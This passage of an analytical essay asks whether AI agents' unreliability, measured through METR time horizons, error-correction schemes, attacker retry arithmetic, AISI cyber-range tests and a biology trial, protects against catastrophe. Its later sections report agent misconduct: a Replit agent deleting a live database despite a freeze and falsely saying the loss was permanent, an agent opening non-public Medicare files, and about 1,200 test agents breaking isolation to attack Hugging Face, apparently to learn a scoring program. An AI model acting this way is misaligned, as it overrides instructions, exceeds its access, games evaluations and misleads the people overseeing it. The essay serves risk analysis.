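For q = 0.8 this gives 0.322h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For q = 0.99 it gives 0.0145h, or about 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

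Ord claimed only that METR's data gave no good reason to assume anything more complicated than a constant hazard. He thought the fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their success rate at 12 hours was still above 20%. They may have repaired their mistakes, or the result may have come from averaging stronger and weaker people together.

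The half-life model can also be used to forecast how long reliability will lag behind capability. Raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 99% takes about six doublings of the horizon. If the trend continued, that would take nearly four years at Ord's figure of seven months per doubling, or about two years at four months per doubling.

### The Claude Opus 4.5 result

The constant-hazard model fits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. A constant hazard would then give an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The prediction was much closer for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 19 minutes compared with a measured 15.

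Part of the mismatch is probably noise, since the original set had few long tasks and METR's upper limit for the 50% horizon was over 20 hours. But the 80% horizons of other agents also tend to fall short of the prediction, and researchers have offered several explanations.

One is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, so that an agent which gets past the beginning will probably finish. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a reanalysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

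success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, as in the half-life model, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted value was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer AI models had lower hazards throughout but similar values of k. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's value to be close to the human one, because that would explain its odd pair of horizons, and he wrote that he was puzzled when it wasn't.

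The same pattern can appear even when the hazard rate on each task is constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. Its overall 50% horizon is about two hours. If all tasks shared one constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would be 38 minutes, but it is actually 21 minutes, because the agent fails many hard tasks early and still succeeds at most easy ones at long durations. METR's results contain such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

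Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve alone can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5, a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises during the task can produce the standard curve that METR fits. Opus 4.5's low 80% horizon of 27 minutes is therefore no evidence that agents get better at avoiding or repairing errors as they go.

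Repeated runs are more informative. Under a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task four times in a row is as difficult as completing a four-hour task once, since both contain four hours of risk. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one, but in a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's own analysis, no AI model showed clear signs of a falling hazard, and the hazard seemed to rise for the five most capable models in METR's original data. This could mean that errors compound within a task, or that tasks become difficult for agents faster than they become long for people. The evidence is weak, however. On METR's larger set, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed. The test also assumes that hard tasks are equally common at every length,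 and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding.

Perhaps a long task isn't a chain of steps at all. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats its length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. In the simplest version, the agent's chance of winning is h/(h + t). All three curves can pass through the same 50% horizon, but they differ enormously elsewhere. Here is what they imply for a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes:

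| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a task 100 times as long as the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 in 10^30 |
| Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds | 1 in 59,000 |
| Difficulty rating | 72 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 in 101 |

The last column matters most for premise 3. A practitioner who assumes a constant hazard can dismiss a plan far beyond an agent's horizon as impossible. On the difficulty-rating curve, the plan has a 1 in 101 chance of success, which still matters if an attacker can keep trying. The data don't include tasks anywhere near that long, so they can't support either conclusion. They can't settle the 99% horizon either. Ord notes that the fitted Weibull curve puts it at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks,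 and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

### The latest horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's conference paper, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 (METR 2026). Other estimates are closer to four months.

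Estimates of individual agents' time horizons became much less certain as agents improved. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An agent that solves nearly all the hardest tasks fails too rarely for its limit to be estimated well.

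The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question what a doubling means, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. 80% horizons in that range may also be unstable, since a slight change in an agent's success rate there can change the estimate a lot.

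In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but AI models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, METR staff considered none of the designs useful.

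Ordinary work may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He calculated that the 80% horizons on real work were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than the METR-based estimates. This is one commentator's estimate, and it compares different kinds of task, but it fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

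A rough calculation shows what the trend would mean for premise 2. Five years of full-time work by one person is about 10,000 hours. A 16-hour horizon would reach that length after just over nine doublings, or about three years at four months each. If real horizons are 40 times shorter than measured ones, it would take five or six more doublings, or less than two more years at the same pace. A gap of that size is a good reason to doubt what agents can do today, but it supports decades of safety only if the doubling slows sharply or the gap keeps growing. Naam argues that the gap is growing.

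### Detecting and repairing errors

Under the formula p^n, any error ends the task. In practice, an agent can often fix a mistake that a tool reports, and only errors that go unnoticed, or are noticed too late, end the task.

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, and a check catches 90% of those errors so that the agent can repeat the step. The chance of an uncaught error is then about 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. A check that catches 99% of errors raises it to 99%. Better tests can therefore achieve what would otherwise take a much better model, even though the agent is no more accurate.

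Ord may have been right to suspect that the agents of early 2025 recovered badly from mistakes, but METR's conference paper gives some evidence that agents have been getting better at it. In that paper, Kwa, West and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better "ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and tool use.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a long but trivial task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the facts, so only execution could go wrong. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps, and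 the models then made more mistakes of their own. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before each answer largely did.

An agent that has made one mistake is sometimes more likely to make another. In those cases, p^n is too optimistic an estimate of its chance of succeeding over n steps, because p, the chance of getting each step right, falls after the first error. Developers can address this fairly simply by using a reasoning model or by starting each step with a record that leaves out earlier mistakes.

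### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the same problem with early computers, whose parts failed often. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed it in lectures in 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His solution was to build in redundancy by carrying each signal on several lines and taking a majority vote among them at every stage, so that a few wrong lines get corrected before the error spreads.

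With three independent lines, each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only if at least two lines are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Three votes cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five cut it to 0.9%. The gain is larger when the parts are already more reliable. With a 1% error rate per step, a chain of 1,000 steps almost never succeeds. Three votes on each step raise its chance of success to about 74%, and five raise it to 99%.

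This assumes a perfect vote-counter, which von Neumann did not have. If the counter itself gives the wrong result with probability e, and each incoming line is wrong with probability x, the chance of a wrong output is:

e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)

If each vote counter fails 1% of the time (e = 1%) and each line starts out wrong 10% of the time, the error rate falls to 3.7% after one round of three-way voting and 1.4% after two. It then settles just above 1%, however many rounds follow. The last counter can still fail, but errors no longer accumulate. Three-way voting works this way as long as e is below one in six. Above that, the signal gradually becomes no more accurate than a coin toss. A machine can therefore be reliable even when its parts are not, provided that the parts are good enough and fail independently.

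Copies of a language model often don't fail independently. Suppose the error rate is still 10%, but half the errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong in the same way. Three votes then lower the rate only to 5.8%, five lower it to 5.1%, and no number of votes will get it below 5%. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found signs of this in METR's data. When an agent attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Voting would not help with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed. Using models from different companies might help, but Toloka found that rivals' models failed at the same business tasks in the same way.

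### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) is the clearest demonstration of error correction in language models. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

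The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of the language model, which saw the rule for choosing a move, the previous move and the current position of the discs. It returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, then went on to the next move. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning.

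If the correct answer has probability p and all wrong answers agree, the chance that a wrong one gets three votes ahead first is:

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))³)

If a single attempt at a step is right 99.8% of the time, voting cuts the error rate to about eight in a billion per step. The chance of any error over the whole puzzle is then less than 1%, whereas without voting the model would have almost no chance of finishing. If single attempts are right only 99% of the time, a perfect run would happen about a third of the time, even with voting.

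Meyerson and colleagues' system completed the puzzle without error. After the first three votes, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, so those first votes accounted for nearly all the cost. A few moves took far more votes than the others, which suggests that errors were correlated across calls. Discarding the malformed answers reduced this problem.

This result disproves the simple version of the compounding argument, that a system built on an error-prone model must break down over a long enough chain. But few tasks suit the method as well as this one. Each move has only one right answer, and the position of the discs contains all the information needed for the next call. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to revise a plan that stopped working. A wrong answer also does no harm before the vote, because no disc has moved yet.

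METR's typical example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Starting each step with no record of the previous ones would not work there. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task.

### Steps that nobody can check or undo

Some real work resembles the puzzle in that each step can be checked. A programmer can move a large program to a new language one function at a time and test each function against the original. Mathematicians can write proofs in a form that a computer checks line by line. Parts of a cyberattack are similar, since an attacker can write and test code on a private copy of the target's software. Compounding errors make this kind of work more expensive, but they don't prevent it from being finished.

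Other steps have no reliable test, or allow only one attempt. An agent that has to persuade a particular official can't take back a message that made him suspicious. A plan that depends on secrecy has many steps like this, because a mistake that alerts the defenders does its damage at once. Laboratory work is in between. Researchers can repeat a failed experiment, but a result that arrives late may not show them which step went wrong.

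When a plan includes both steps that can be corrected and steps that can't, the formula applies mainly to those that can't. Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps, and all but 50 can be checked and repeated until they are right. If the agent succeeds at each of the 50 with probability 98%, the plan works about 36% of the time. If better planning cuts the 50 to 25, it works about 60% of the time. The agent could also rehearse a step in simulation or leave it to a human accomplice. A practitioner who argues from compounding error therefore has to show that a catastrophe requires many steps that nobody can rehearse, check or repeat. That claim is more about biology, security or politics than about machine learning.

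Agents may stay weak at these steps for longer. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The steps that are hardest to correct during a task therefore tend to be the hardest to train for, and an agent's record on software is weak evidence of how often it would get them right.

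## Deliberate harm by systems that often fail

How reliable an agent must be depends on what its user loses when it fails. A payroll agent that pays 95% of a company's staff correctly is unusable, because somebody has to find and fix the other 5% every month. But a fraudster who sends 1,000 messages and deceives 5% of the recipients has 50 victims and loses almost nothing from the 950 failures. Practitioners mostly build products, so they learn to judge a system by its failures, whereas an attacker can often ignore the failures and use whatever works.

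An attack that has to stay hidden for months or hit many targets at once needs about as much reliability as a product does. But where a single success is enough, premise 3 (the claim that a catastrophe requires a competence brittle systems lack) depends on how many times the attacker can fail and still keep trying.

### Retries and detection

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts (pass@50) is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

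Whether the attempts are independent depends partly on the choice of targets. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every organisation's defences fail one time in 20, or that one organisation in 20 is always vulnerable and the rest never are. In the second case, an attacker who makes 50 attempts on the same organisation has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who makes a single attempt on each of 50 organisations has a 92% chance. A weak tool is therefore much more useful to a criminal who will take any victim than to a spy who needs one ministry's files.

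Failures can also alert people. Let d be the probability that someone catches a failed attempt and ends the whole effort, for example by arresting the attacker. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails without ending the effort, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance as before. The chance of eventual success, S, therefore satisfies:

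S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of success per attempt | If 1% of failures end the effort | If 20% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 21% | 10% |
| 30% | 98% | 68% | 46% |
| 60% | 99% | 88% | 75% |

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a persistent attacker has an 84% chance of eventually succeeding when 1% of failures end the effort, but only a 21% chance when 20% do. When the chance of success per attempt is small, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio between that chance and the chance that a failure ends the effort. An attacker whose tool is one-tenth as likely to work therefore has about the same chance of eventual success if defenders are also one-tenth as likely to stop him after each failure.

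The lower rows show the combined effect of brittleness and detection. Defenders get many warnings from a tool that usually fails, but fewer as it becomes more reliable. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and defenders stop the attacker after half of all failures, the attacker still eventually succeeds three times out of four.

The formula holds only if p stays constant, but defenders may repair the weakness an attacker was probing even if they never find him, lowering p. If each failure cuts the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth, starting from 5%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is only about 40%, even with unlimited attempts. Attackers also learn from failures, which raises p.

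### Tests on simulated networks

Some of the best measurements of p come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's body for testing advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

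A 30% success rate is too low for most commercial products, but an attacker with that rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few runs, the rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

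Attackers can also pay for a system to keep working longer on a single attempt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two simulations, found that multiplying the computation used to run a model by a given factor raised performance by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off.

These networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. In the formula's terms, AISI measured p with d fixed at zero. The models also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. So AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

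AISI then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

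Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but an attacker hardly needs to retry at that rate. Retrying did not help GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. Retries matter most when a model fails often but succeeds occasionally, and on this test that stage either fell between the two OpenAI models or did not occur. A practitioner who watched GPT-5.6 Sol fail repeatedly would have had little warning of what GPT-6 Astra could do.

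Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits on the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no human or AI security team responded to incidents. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put further out of reach, although the models still had no login details.

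The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for the two models' capabilities. That judgement concerns test conditions, and real defences could still lower the models' success rate. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that he also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

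GPT-6 Astra still shows limits in tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the company's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none at the highest level. If its chance of solving those is really zero, retrying will not help, but if it is one in a thousand, an attacker who can make thousands of attempts might still succeed.

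### A spying campaign whose model invented findings

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of attackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes, with high confidence, that the Chinese state sponsors it. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

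Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained login details, but they didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Practitioners can fairly cite this as a case in which hallucination hindered an attacker, though not by much. A small amount of human checking was enough to make an unreliable model useful. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the operators spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing work that took the model one to four hours.

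Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign's sustained activity and spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. By then, some of the intrusions had already succeeded. Still, a model's provider is unusually well placed to raise the chance of detection, because each of the 30 targets could see only the attempts against itself, while Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do to all of them.

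Attackers can avoid this kind of detection by using an open-weight model, which they can download and run on their own computers. AISI found that the most capable open-weight model it had tested for cyberattacks, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. Haigh expects open models with capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Monitoring by providers therefore gives defenders some months of protection against each new level of capability, after which they have to rely on the targets to detect attacks.

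Anthropic sells the model described in its account, and outside researchers questioned how much of the attack was new. The AI Incident Database reproduces a news report in which one of them, Kevin Beaumont, says the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". He may be right, but an attacker doesn't need a new method if an old one starts to take less work.

British reports from a year later fit that description. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. But the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, which makes retries easier. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, organisations reported more such attacks to the NCSC in November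 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from greater awareness, since victims can only report an attack as AI-assisted if they recognise that it used AI.

### The biology trial

Laboratory work gives much more support to the brittleness argument. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The participants worked without guidance in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The trial's three core tasks together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

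Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The models were from mid-2025, had the developers' safety filters turned off, and often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and materials. People who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but asked for the right materials at about the same rate. A novice can't easily spot such a mistake, and an experiment may take days to reveal it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

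The models may have helped a little. They seemed most useful for growing cells, where 69% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five of the trial's tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and more than a doubling of the success rate, but not a tenfold increase.

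The comparison of completion rates is weak evidence against a moderate effect because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence.

The trial allowed unlimited attempts at each task, so participants could retry, as an attacker could, but most still made little progress. Many procedures took several days, which limited the number of attempts possible in eight weeks, and a novice who didn't know why an experiment had failed could easily repeat the mistake.

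A real project would be harder than the trial, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. But they warn against treating their result as a worst case, since people will get better at using language models and the models will have better tools. The trial also tested novices, who may be less able than trained biologists to recognise a wrong answer. It is weak evidence of what an experienced team could do with a model from late 2026.

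### When failure protects people

Brittleness protects people when an attempt is costly, slow, visible or irreversible. The effect is large even if the tool is equally unreliable in every case. Here the chance of success is always 5% per attempt:

| Kind of attempt | Assumption | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and unnoticed | 50 attempts | 92% |
| Costly or slow | 4 attempts | 19% |
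| Visible | 20% of failures end the effort | 21% |
| Irreversible | 1 attempt | 5% |

The cost of each attempt can determine which row applies. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per solution. If a failed run against some harder target also cost $168, $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. If each attempt instead required $2,500 worth of equipment, the same budget would pay for only four.

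An attacker can sometimes reduce the consequences of failure by rehearsing on a private copy of the target's software, where nobody sees him fail. The real attack may still fail because the copy differs from the original. A laboratory experiment is harder to rehearse this way because each attempt takes the same time and materials, even in private.

Defenders can also use a tool that often fails. If a model finds a real flaw in one search out of 20, a software company can run it repeatedly and repair the flaws it finds. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports Drew Breunig's conclusion that, to keep software secure, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Defenders can start before the software is released, but they lose that advantage if they are slow to install repairs. The NCSC now advises organisations to install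 them within hours.

### The distance to catastrophe

The damage in the cyber cases falls far short of a catastrophe. GTG-1002 stole information. In November 2026, an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, but benefit and pension payments continued as normal. The British prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. A country can suffer many serious attacks and recover from them. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant attacks of all kinds in the year to August 2026.

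Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe, as Epoch AI notes. A few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare events, but they do count against the idea that a high score on such tests is enough to bring one about. Attackers also need a reason to cause a catastrophe. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, and thieves and spies generally want the victim's society to keep functioning.

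To cause a catastrophe, a cyberattack would probably have to succeed against many essential systems before people could restore any of them. Retries help an attacker much less with this kind of attack. If an attacker had to break into ten particular systems, with an independent 84% chance of eventual success at each, he would get into all ten only about 18% of the time. At 21% each, the chance would be about 1 in 6 million. Both figures could be considerably higher if the systems shared software, since a single flaw might open all ten. Even then, the attacker would have to do lasting damage faster than people could disconnect and repair the machines.

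Biology is different because a pathogen can spread after a single release, so one success could in principle be enough to cause a catastrophe. But biological attacks require slow physical work, and failed attempts take more time and money than in other domains. Societies can recover from most of the harms that are easier to retry. This difference is a better reason to expect low risk than the models' failure rate alone, but it would weaken if simulations or automated laboratories made biological experiments as cheap and private to repeat as running a program.

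## Accidents caused by unreliable systems with real access

An unreliable system's failures mostly protect other people when someone uses it as a weapon, but in an accident they cause the damage. The amount of damage depends on the system's skill and on its access, meaning what it can read, change or set in motion. A wrong number in a chat window may mislead one reader, but the same number in a program that sets drug doses can kill a patient.

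Premise 3 of the brittleness argument holds that a catastrophe requires a competence that brittle systems lack. Critics reply that enough access can make up for missing competence. The number of errors that get through depends on more than how often the system is wrong:

uncaught errors = actions × error rate × share of errors that nobody stops

Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and staff catch 90% of the errors, so one error a day gets through. The next version makes errors a tenth as often, so the company lets it take 20,000 actions a day and cuts back on checking until staff catch only half the errors. Now ten errors a day get through. Each may also do more harm if the company has given the better agent access to payments or medical records.

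### Mediocre AI with wide access

Marcus made this reply in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. He worried about what he called "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but has very many users and growing access to the world. One of his examples was Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. He argued that in human history "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

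Marcus sees the technology much as practitioners who dismiss the risk do. He thinks language models are unreliable, agrees with LeCun that they are an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI, and did not expect machines to start rapidly improving themselves soon. He reaches a different conclusion because he rejects premise 3.

Marcus's nuclear example shows that someone with enough access needs little intelligence to do enormous harm, but not that anyone would give a mediocre system that much access. States surround nuclear weapons with procedures because they expect people to make mistakes. Much of the essay is also about misuse. Marcus suggests that language models make terrorism and mass propaganda easier, and that these could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a pathogen. In those scenarios, people supply the intent and much of the competence. He doesn't estimate the probability.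 He explains that a 1% figure in one of his tweets was a thought experiment, though he insists that the true figure isn't zero.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues deal more directly with accidents in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine essay by three academics in Montreal and a Google vice president. They write that AI could accidentally cause many deaths, "potentially even millions", and that flawed, not very intelligent systems are more likely to do this than superintelligent ones. Their main example is AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system. They compare it to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which has no intelligence and sets off its bombs whenever a fixed set of conditions occurs.

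In the same essay, Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. They point out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, and that replacing those people would require a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build and give humans many chances to intervene. They share the practitioners' doubts about extinction, but they base them on this dependence rather than on AI's unreliability, which they think makes an accident with mass deaths more likely.

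Richards and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and it is hard to judge. Flawed systems already exist in large numbers and superintelligent ones don't, which favours their claim. But a government is less likely to put a system in charge of weapons if everyone can see that it is flawed. The most dangerous system may be one that performs well enough in testing to earn trust and then fails in conditions the tests left out, as the sepsis program did in hospitals. Richards and colleagues think nearly everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, and if governments do so, their main example will not happen.

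### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his own account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, but he tried and recovered the data.

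The agent lacked skill in at least one respect, since its statement about recovery was false, and it disobeyed an explicit instruction. But the outcome depended just as much on configuration, because Lemkin's agent could run commands on the live database, while many software teams would have confined it to a copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That change would limit the damage from a mistaken command to a copy, without making the agent more skilled or obedient.

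*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk. One of them discusses a similar case, in which a coding agent deleted part of a live database. This expert puts the damage at perhaps thousands of dollars for a small company, and says that the same mistake in a federal database of air passengers would cause "mayhem". The agent is equally capable in both cases, and only its access differs.

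### Medicare files and the Hugging Face break-in

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files at Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' probes of US government sites and had paused training its latest models.

Here the agent had enough skill to reach files it should have left alone. Whether it disobeyed depends on its instructions. An agent told to use public sources breaks a rule by opening private files, but one told only to gather information on a subject does not. Configuration matters on both sides, because OpenAI decides which outside sites an agent can contact and the owner of the files decides what a visitor must prove before opening them. Unlike Lemkin's records, the privacy of a file cannot be restored after an outsider has read it.

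The break-in at Hugging Face went much further. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had supposedly isolated them from one another and the outside world. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

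The agents were skilled enough to get into a real company's systems. Individual agents did not have to be dependable, because they shared what they found. One agent's success could become available to all the others, while most failures wasted only computing time.

The agents also went far outside the task. LeCun blames the people who did not isolate the environment properly, and Ng treats the attack as an engineering problem. Both are right that better isolation would have prevented it. But poor isolation does no harm if a program never tries to get out, and engineers have left ordinary software in badly isolated test environments for decades without it attacking another company. The accident required the configuration error and agents that would try to exploit it and had the skill to succeed.

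Detection was slow as well. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Nothing irreparable seems to have happened in that week, but an operator that takes a week to recognise its own agents' work can't count on stopping a faster accident while it is still small.

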